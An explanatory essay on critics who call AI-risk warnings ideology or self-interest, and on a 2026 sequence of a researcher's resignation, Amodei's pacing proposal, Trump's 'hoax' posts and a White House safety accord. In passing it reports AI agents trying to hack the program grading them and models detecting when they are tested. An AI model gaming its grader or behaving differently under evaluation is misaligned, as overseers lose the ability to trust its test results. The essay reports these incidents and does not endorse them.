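Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, have made the most elaborate charge of ideology. They were writing a paper about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of an event with both of them, they kept having to interrupt themselves to list the movements that each person belonged to. Bostrom alone had ties to nearly all of them. So they made up an acronym, TESCREAL, from the names:

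- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically;
- Extropianism, an organised form of transhumanism from the early 1990s;
- singularitarianism, which puts special emphasis on a moment when AI starts to improve itself very fast;
- cosmism, which adds the colonisation and re-engineering of space;
- rationalism, a community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to reason better;
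- effective altruism;
- longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres link the AGI movement to eugenics through transhumanism. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Torres says some of them then asked why they should stop at the best possible human rather than create a superior species. From the 1970s, genetic engineering suggested faster methods than breeding, as nanotechnology and AI did later. Gebru had expected only a loose resemblance between these ideas and the AGI movement, and was surprised to find what she considered a direct link. Ben Goertzel, a cosmist, helped produce the first book on AGI, published in 2007, and as she reads him, he wants AGI in order to create beings that are no longer human. Torres, who had belonged to the community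 for years, also found racist, sexist and ableist attitudes throughout it.

Gebru and Torres argue that people who warn about AI and people who want to speed it up belong to the same movement. In their account, both groups hope for immortality, vastly greater intelligence and the colonisation of space, and they disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everybody first. This helps to explain why people who fear the technology so often build it.

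In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan concedes that an outsider can see assumptions that Andreessen and Yudkowsky share without noticing, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and free speech. But people can share assumptions without sharing an ideology. Plenty of effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan thinks Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all.

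Brennan also answers an accusation that Gebru and Cegłowski both make, that the worry rests on a minute chance of disaster multiplied by trillions of future people. Philosophers do discuss such sums, but mostly as paradoxes to escape from. The people who have changed careers over AI generally expect it soon and think the danger is substantial. Hinton, for instance, puts it at 10 to 20 per cent. At those odds, the risk to the eight billion people alive today is reason enough for alarm, without longtermism. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years.

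Torres's own position supports Brennan's argument. Torres rejects all seven ideologies but still favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants. The wish to stop AI therefore does not have to come from those ideologies.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records the complaint that elites care about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI in any other way. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro tried to measure how much AI research neglects other people's suffering. They used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of the papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

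Those last figures are less striking than they look because the model had to put each paper into exactly one category, and its instructions assigned discrimination to ethics and loss of control to safety. A paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics, however dangerous the bias was. The result is also compatible with ordinary specialisation, so it doesn't show that safety researchers inherited anything from eugenics.

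But Silva has a better argument, which is that whoever defines "safety" influences which harms companies promise to act on. In published frameworks, companies commit to adding safeguards or holding a model back if it poses certain dangers. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no threshold for racial discrimination. Those of Nvidia and the AI company Cohere are exceptions. One can accept this criticism and still think loss of control is a serious danger.

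### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Critics on the political right have focused more on money. In 2023 Andreessen called worry about AI risk a cult and said that some people earned their living as doomers. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires to manufacture the American public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reported the post for Fortune in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

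Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that work on existential risk from AI. She named four main donors to these groups: Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most.

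In a post on X, Weiss-Blatt gave two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, and said that both had left out $665 million for the Future of Life Institute. Including it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute accounts for more than half of the lower total and more than 40 per cent of the higher one.

Critics have also produced other figures, which measure different things. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. Pirate Wires, a publication hostile to effective altruism, wrote that six grantmakers close to the movement had given out $1.25 billion in 2025. Effective altruists also fund malaria nets and other causes, so that figure does not measure a year's spending on AI risk alone.

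These records show that a few rich people have paid for much of the field, so Weiss-Blatt can fairly call it top-down. A group that depends on one foundation also has an obvious reason not to annoy it. But the records do not show that $1 billion went on "propaganda", as Sacks put it. The donors Weiss-Blatt identified were paying to study the risk as well as to publicise it, and some of Open Philanthropy's money went to technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The hundreds of entries on her map include university laboratories and blogs. Grant records also do not show whether the recipients coordinated, or whether they would have said something else without the money.

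The records also don't show that the money changed anyone's mind. Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI would do more good than harm, against 39 per cent in the United States, but the two countries differ in many ways besides Dustin Moskovitz's donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the campaign Sacks described either failed or was promoting different fears.

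Sacks also left out the money on his own side. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into promoting AI through new super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit. Another Gizmodo article described a New York Times investigation that counted more than 430 investments by Sacks in cryptocurrency and AI companies. Sacks called the Times's reporting a "hoax".

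The donors are also harder to separate from the industry than Sacks suggested. TNW noted that money for AI safety comes largely from the same handful of AI companies, through founders' shares, employees' shares or company budgets. Two years before Sacks's post, Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) examined the influence of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) in Washington and reached the opposite conclusion from his, accusing the foundation of protecting the profits of the big AI firms and their investors.

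Sacks has given other reasons for rejecting the warnings. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, reported Sacks's view that humans were still in control of AI, a claim about the technology that readers can check against what AI systems do. Leading figures in the Trump administration preferred the argument about effective altruism when they returned to the subject in September 2026.

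### Complaints about harm

Huang made a different complaint in January 2026. He said well-respected people had done a lot of damage by spreading a story of doom, and were frightening people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He was accusing them of irresponsibility, a charge that could apply equally to people with no ideology. ITIF had made much the same complaint about research funding ten years earlier, but AI was well funded in the decade that followed. Huang also assumed that more investment makes AI safer, which many of the people he was criticising doubt.

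Other critics argued in 2026 that apocalyptic language encourages violence. Their reasoning is that someone who believes a few engineers are about to kill everybody may decide that attacking them is self-defence, even if the person who gave the warning never suggested violence.

Brennan had already discussed a similar problem on the critics' side, the death threats Torres has received. Brennan wrote that if one person in ten thousand thinks such threats are acceptable, critics will receive them, but that it is unreasonable to blame the other 9,999. People who warn about AI can make the same defence. It has limits, because a speaker who knows that a few listeners may be unstable has good reason to choose words carefully and condemn violence plainly. But the charge does not show that a speaker should keep quiet, because if the danger is real, silence could lead to far more deaths than the warning.

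Yudkowsky is the awkward case because he has supported a hypothetical treaty that would permit military strikes on countries building forbidden AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres considers this reckless. Brennan replies that governments have made such calculations since 1945, and that a moratorium like the one Torres wants would also need some threat to enforce it. The treaty would authorize governments to use force, not individuals to attack engineers.

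### One label, opposite aims

The people who call AI warnings an ideology agree on little else. The table shows how sincere they think the warnings are and what they want to happen instead.

| Critic | Where the worry comes from | Do the believers mean it? | What the critic wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier | Religion in technical dress | Yes | Pay for the people whose work AI uses |
| Cegłowski | Religious instinct and too much cleverness | Yes | Attention to surveillance and the misuse of AI |
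| Chiang | The habits of technology companies | Probably | Companies that consider the harm they do |
| Gebru and Torres | Futurist philosophies with roots in eugenics | Yes; Torres once did | An end to the race for AGI |
| Sacks | Billionaires' money | He calls it propaganda | Little regulation, and victory over China |

Sacks wants to free the AI industry from regulation, while Gebru and Torres want it to stop its most ambitious work. The claim that "even the critics agree" the warnings are ideological is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which critics are meant and what they propose to do about AI.

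These critics do share a dislike of effective altruism that has little to do with AI. Gebru distrusted the movement from the start because it seemed abstract to her and did not connect people with their own communities. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* objects that effective altruists try to turn complex choices, such as whether to fund malaria prevention or local teachers, into "impartial" equations. Pirate Wires, from the right, complains that effective altruists treat your preference for your own daughter over a distant stranger as an evolutionary defect. All three criticisms are versions of an old objection to impartial ethics. It may be a good objection, but it doesn't bear on whether the warnings about AI are correct.

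Some of those who call AI warnings an ideology hold a creed of their own, techno-optimism, the belief that faster technological progress is the answer to most human problems. Brennan summarises Andreessen's position as the belief that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it have the blood of the sick and starving on their hands. This position includes the same ideas of salvation, urgency and sin that Cegłowski found among people who warn about AI. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) reports that Andreessen's Twitter profile described him for a while as a "TESCREAList". He may have been joking, but Gebru and Torres would agree with the description.

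Critics on the left also have commitments. Silva interprets AI safety using the work of the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the modern West treats the white, bourgeois man as representative of all humanity. Torres has called for humility, attunement to nature and an end to economic growth. These commitments don't make them wrong. Silva also said in advance which results would count against the theory, which most people in this dispute have not done.

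### What a history of ideas can show

If nearly everyone in the argument has an ideology, having one does not show that someone is wrong. The history of these ideas can still explain why the warnings took the form they did and why researchers paid more attention to some harms than to others. It can also show that many people who agree learned their opinion from the same few books or took money from the same few donors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

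Tracing an opinion's origins cannot establish whether it is true, and sometimes cannot even single out the people being criticized. The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* points out that Lanier's "new religion" is not very new. The historian David Noble had traced religious hopes for technology back to the beginning of the last millennium. A history that long could include many technologies, some of which worked.

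Cegłowski gives an example in the same talk, though he uses it to show how little anyone understands the mind. The alchemists were obsessed with mercury, which poisoned them and gave them strange thoughts, and they wanted to turn base metals into gold. Someone who judged that ambition by its origins would have correctly called it mysticism, yet physicists have since achieved it, although the gold they produce is radioactive.

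## What happened when the heads of rival AI companies agreed in September 2026?

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

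Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such a technology.

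The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making an AI system's goals match what its developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

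Hubinger's number is a personal estimate, and its deadline changed as people repeated it. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, gave it as the chance of extinction "this decade", which moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030. The mistake is understandable, because Coxon had written that the people building AI thought it could kill everybody by the end of the decade.

### What Coxon gave up

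Coxon had also written that this was "not a marketing stunt". In *Scoop*, an Axios interview, he told Mills (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, however, so he kept a financial interest in the industry.

Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, though not that he was right. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what the race would make companies do later, such as skipping steps in the oversight process. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

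Others can check one thing Coxon reported from his daily work, that models now detect when they are being tested and reason about it. If he is right, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, even if the rest of his warning is wrong.

His posts had 115 million views within a day and 169 million by 13 September, which paddo put at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, the head of the company Jacob had just left, said of the warning, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

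### What Amodei proposed, and who backed him

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Two things had changed his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that, since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which, as Amodei describes it, OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack into the program that graded them. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

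Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could report incidents and check whether the company kept its promises. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff for the same purpose. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever other companies did. He proposed that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He warned that some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

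The essay was more modest than many of the headlines about it. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training or technical progress. He dismissed the 2023 call for a pause, which Musk had signed, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the danger from them. He compared slowing down to study them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thought current models were different and that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

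Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Google DeepMind joined them. Stephanie Chan, one of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, had noted in July that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, supported the *ability* to slow down. That is a narrower position than wanting to slow down now.

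The endorsements were newsworthy because these men compete for the same customers and staff. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement, though with other forces still pushing for acceleration. But the essay committed only Anthropic, and only to the evaluators. People who agree that AI should advance more slowly may still disagree about by how much, who should measure the pace and what should happen to a company that cheats. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) added in its headline that putting the agreement into practice was harder.

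Altman's later conduct suggests that a company can support "pacing" while most of its business continues at full speed. On 29 September he said that OpenAI would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that on the same day the company launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. None of this contradicts a promise to be careful.

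### "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission"

David Sacks, who by then chaired President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, replied over the weekend that if the companies wanted to stop, they should stop. He wrote that they did not need anyone's permission, or a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. He argued that trading some of a model's power for reliability was good business, because a company whose product enabled a seriously damaging cyberattack would face enormous legal liability, and customers already avoided models that behaved unpredictably.

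This argument is better than Sacks's earlier one about billionaires' money. A company can do a lot alone, as Amodei's commitment on evaluators showed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had made a similar point from the other side of the debate when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the US government got involved.

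But Sacks did not address the reason companies give for wanting rules, which is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't. Liability solves this problem only if every competitor fears it equally. His argument also implies that the models might do something very bad, since otherwise Anthropic and OpenAI would not face massive liability for them. Sacks disputed who should act on the danger and why, but he did not challenge much of the danger itself.

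The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative publication, quoted Sacks at length and agreed with him in its editorial *Hey Dario* (2026). The editorial identified Amodei in its second sentence as "the effective altruist", without explaining what effective altruism was or how it had affected his reasoning. Readers who already disliked the movement needed no explanation. The editors also called him a phony and told the technology elite to "shut up and code".

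The editorial did make a policy argument, that coordinating the pace of AI development with China would give away America's lead. But it left out Amodei's conditions. He had written that democracies should coordinate with authoritarian governments only as far as possible, and should take seriously the problem of verifying compliance. Even with those conditions, such a deal might be impossible to verify, which would have been a serious objection.

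Instead the editors cited a comparison between Amodei and Robert Oppenheimer, who wanted international control of atomic energy and told President Truman in 1945 that he had blood on his hands. Truman later called him a "crybaby scientist". The story shows that Truman disliked being lectured by a remorseful inventor. It is an odd way to argue that an inventor's fears are silly, because Oppenheimer's fears were about nuclear weapons.

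### The hoax posts

During a visit to Ireland on 13 September, Trump described people who wanted to slow AI down as a negative force. The next day he posted a string of messages on Truth Social, his own network. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) quoted one in which he said the claim that AI was going to "take over the World" was a hoax. In another, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, he said he was also breaking the hoax that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Neither Coxon's posts nor Amodei's essay depended on marching robots, which are easier to ridicule than a network of hijacked computers.

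Stan (2026) reported in *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* that Trump compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Trump also said President Xi had just announced that Beijing would not obstruct AI, but did not say where Xi had announced it. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Although he called the warnings a hoax, he wrote that AI did need one guardrail, "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

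That same day, President Trump telephoned Jensen Huang while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, at a conference run by the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Huang took the call, and Trump assured thousands of executives and investors over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, suggested that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own and saw the revolt over safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history. This explanation fits the posts well, but like Trump's remarks about the companies, it is a guess about motive.

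Politicians quickly took sides, mostly along party lines. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson, both Republicans, backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act. However, the Republican senator Josh Hawley had put his name to a bill on evaluating AI risks. The conservative press also varied in its response. The American Conservative covered the essay in a short news item, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026), two days before the Free Beacon's editorial appeared.

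### Rational anxiety, irresponsible talk

One hostile response came from Andrew Sharp, a writer who describes himself as a relative outsider to technology. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) granted that anxiety about AI was rational, but he found the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible". In his view, leaders of the field had projected their own fears onto millions of people too busy with jobs and families to check them.

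Sharp made nearly every kind of reply to a warning in one essay. He wrote that "some people are just crazy". He called AI's leaders "zealous ideologues with high IQs" who knew little of the world beyond San Francisco, and complained that they were jittery, off-putting and "profoundly secular", unlike the preacher's son and the Buddhist hippie who had led the industry before them. Trump had accused them of fraud, but Sharp accused them of bad judgement and allowed that they might be sincere and well-intentioned.

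He also gave reasons unrelated to anyone's personality. Biological weapons are very hard to make in practice. Launching nuclear weapons almost always requires several people. Most large companies and banks keep backups disconnected from any network, so an attacker cannot wipe out their records. These facts make some popular catastrophe stories less likely, but they don't cover routes that nobody has thought of. A reader could also accept all of them without believing that Amodei was a zealot.

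Sharp's other good argument was that Amodei and others at OpenAI thought the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, and nobody now regards it as a menace. Past false alarms are a fair reason to doubt the next warning, but how much doubt is justified depends on how similar the cases are, and GPT-2 could not have organised an attack on anybody's computers. Sharp also called the leaders' fears vague and unfalsifiable. That reasonably describes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophe, but the botnet forecast had a timeframe of six to twelve months, and people who test the hacking skills of AI systems can track whether it is coming true.

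Others drew the opposite lesson. A host of the podcast Pod Save America wrote that he took the warnings very seriously because they came from the people building the technology. Sharp thought this reasoning was exactly backwards. Stanciuc read Hubinger's reply as evidence of a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seemed to believe in the risk and nobody believed they could stop alone.

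### Ten thousand posts

Two weeks after the essay, Tyler Johnston tried to trace the source of the attacks in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), written for the newsletter Model Republic. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from Twitter, now X. He identified dozens of accounts that had promoted the case against the people giving warnings, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and others tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, which evaluates AI models and which Amodei had named as a possible embedded evaluator, or argued, as Sacks did, that existing liability law could take the place of regulation.

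Every line of attack became much more common just after Coxon's resignation. Johnston concluded that an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had produced and amplified much of the argument. He named the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the industry-affiliated advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and Alliance for the Future, which campaigns against regulation without disclosing its donors. He also noted that the White House had reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

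Johnston openly sides against the attackers. He thinks they have "less-than-pure motivations" and that their accusation applies as much to them as to their targets. He concedes that groups warning about AI are numerous and well funded and deserve scepticism too. He also reports that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry, and that a few were on the left and regarded safety fears as industry hype.

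His method does not support all of his conclusions. He picked the accounts because they were pushing the narrative, so their posts cannot show how much of it came from everybody else. Attacks would also be expected to rise in September without any campaign. Suppose a group of critics posts about AI 100 times in a normal week and attacks effective altruists in 10 of those posts. If a resignation then goes viral and they post 1,000 times, with 100 attacks, the number of attacks has risen tenfold even though the critics are no more hostile. People who had disliked effective altruism for years now had an audience. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, and polling he cites suggests that AI's salience rose more in one week than in the previous year.

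The institutional ties are stronger evidence than the graphs. Andreessen Horowitz funds some of the political advocacy that Johnston describes, and readers are entitled to know that when they see its partners and the groups it pays making the same argument. But people with the same interests often say the same things without anyone telling them to. To show that somebody directed them, Johnston would need evidence such as shared drafts, payments for particular posts or instructions.

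Sacks and his co-hosts had made the same mistake in the other direction, inferring a plan because many people said similar things in the same week. When the warnings spread, they suggested a coordinated "psyop" (organised psychological manipulation) connected with the coming elections and the threat from open-source AI. Coxon's resignation is enough to explain the timing of both waves.

### From the hoax to the accord

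On 29 September, fifteen days after the hoax posts, Trump gathered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and Nvidia at the White House, where they signed a one-page AI safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord was voluntary.

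The accord was largely consistent with Trump's earlier rejection of regulation, since it left the companies to police themselves and referred only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Its controls are also useful against ordinary failures, so someone who thinks an AI takeover is nonsense could sign it in good conscience. In practice, though, the administration had accepted outside evaluators, which was the first thing Amodei had asked for. That month it also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei later applauded them.

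The people in the room still disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters that it was "a start". Sacks wrote that thanks to Trump's leadership the companies were "accepting responsibility", as if the matter were closed. Basu still called Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman" the following day, so signing had not won him much goodwill.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and he outlined a law that would go well beyond the accord. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would govern the overall pace of frontier AI development. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to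 believe that nobody could build AI safely.

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Although the delay was short, these steps were close to what Sacks had demanded in September, that a company slow down without waiting for anyone's permission.

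By then Amodei was also drawing complaints that he was too cheerful. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, found it frustrating that Amodei kept opening with AI's great potential and the assurance that all would be well if everyone did their jobs. He objected that Amodei asserted this without arguing for it. The complaint about the essay is fair, since Hubinger had said in September that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

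### Compared with 2017

When Musk and Zuckerberg quarrelled in 2017, a listener could reasonably decide to wait because the experts disagreed. There was less reason to wait in September 2026, but still some, because Huang and Zuckerberg never joined the call for a slower pace. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that both men were at the White House for the accord. Zuckerberg, who had once called doomsday talk irresponsible, spoke there in favour of several layers of auditing. He said the public needed to be confident that the technology worked as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

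Agreement among rivals did not stop the attacks on the people giving the warnings, and it led to some new ones. Musk had been called ignorant or vain for voicing alarm on his own, but when several company heads shared that opinion, Sacks called them a cartel. Karpf wanted more regulation and Sacks wanted less, but Karpf was no more willing to let the company heads set the pace.

The complaint about expertise also reversed. In 2018 Oren Etzioni had dismissed the people who sided with Musk as outsiders to AI science. In 2026 the warnings came from people who trained the models, and the complaint was that they knew too little about anything else. Sharp proposed treating "the frontier AI community as fringe activists", partly because its members spent so much time with one another.

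The agreement still counts against the theory that one company invented the danger to promote itself, because its competitors would have had good reason to say so. It is weaker evidence of the danger than four independent judgements would be. These men have read the same research, hired from the same small group of people and watched the same incident at Hugging Face, and the rules they asked for would apply to all of them and to any newcomer.

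## Are the warnings self-serving, and would that make them false?

The company heads who called for a slower pace in September 2026 all sold AI. Sceptics have offered three commercial reasons why such people would warn the public about their own product: to advertise its power, to distract from the harm it already does, and to win rules that shut out rivals. Outsiders can partly test these explanations, because a company that warned for one of these reasons would behave differently from one whose leaders were simply frightened.

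The simplest explanation is that the warnings are advertising. A machine that could wipe out humanity can presumably also do routine office work, so a frightening product sounds like a good one. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a post on his technology blog, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that it is called "existential risk". If he is right, we would expect companies to have started warning when they had something to sell. We would also expect them to emphasize how powerful their systems are and keep quiet about anything that would put buyers off, such as Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Other firms that sell AI would be issuing similar warnings.

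According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of extinction draws concern away from harms AI already causes. Researchers have tested by experiment whether it has this effect on readers, but whether companies intend the effect is a separate question. If they did, the companies with the most present harm to hide would warn the loudest, and they would do so when legislators were about to act on that harm.

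Regulatory capture has the longest history. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). An AI company seeking the same protection from competition would ask for rules that it already met and that smaller rivals could not afford. It would oppose rules that hurt its business, however much safer they made everyone.

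In another version of the charge, the company wants relief from its existing rivals. The writer Cory Doctorow's *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) argues that AI companies lose money on every new customer and lose more with each generation of models, so a moratorium would save their bosses by ending the competition. This is hard to test, since a company might ask for a slower race either because it fears AI or because it is short of money. But Amodei explicitly ruled out a halt, and by September Anthropic had made a profit in two consecutive quarters.

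### The case against a plot

Scott Alexander, who had answered Ted Chiang in 2018, thinks all three accounts are "clearly false". Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as the people who run them, that the people who run them gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

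The dates are Amodei's best evidence. On 27 October 2013 he took part in a strategy discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who worried about superintelligence, the record of which runs to 62 pages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In July 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped that the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate.

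Amodei also acted on this when it annoyed his colleagues. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to the executives that they might avert a "catastrophic" race by building a coalition of laboratories, which would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. According to the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept returning to how to raise more money. Amodei's September 2026 proposal is recognisably the same plan.

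Given these dates, Amodei cannot have made up the fear to sell Claude, Anthropic's model. But he may have found later that it helped to sell it, and people tend to hold on to beliefs that benefit them financially. The dates also don't explain why he repeats his opinion so often, or to whom he chooses to repeat it.

Sam Altman's record is more ambiguous. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023, when ChatGPT was a worldwide success, he said he did not think we were all going to go extinct, and the only drawback he specified in a 2024 essay about the future of AI was upheaval in the labour market. If warnings of danger help to sell chatbots, he stopped giving them when he had the most to sell. A cynic could reply that fear helped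 him attract money and talented researchers at the start, and that he dropped the warnings when he no longer needed them. That also fits the dates, but it does not explain why he endorsed Amodei's call in 2026.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear. This conflicts with the view that the warnings are advertising, because a company inflating the danger for publicity would be calmer in the office than in the newspapers. This is one former employee's word, but other employees could contradict him.

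Alexander's argument that a plot would be stupid has some merit. A company that wanted to look powerful could boast about curing diseases, which would not give governments a reason to seize its product. Trent, who thinks fear is good business, mentions that when Anthropic's own models came under export controls, Yann LeCun joked that the fear-mongering had finally paid off. But companies often do stupid things, including things that lose them money, so Alexander's argument is the weakest of the three.

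### Researchers with nothing to sell

Alexander bases the claim that independent experts are equally worried mainly on a survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In 2024 they questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

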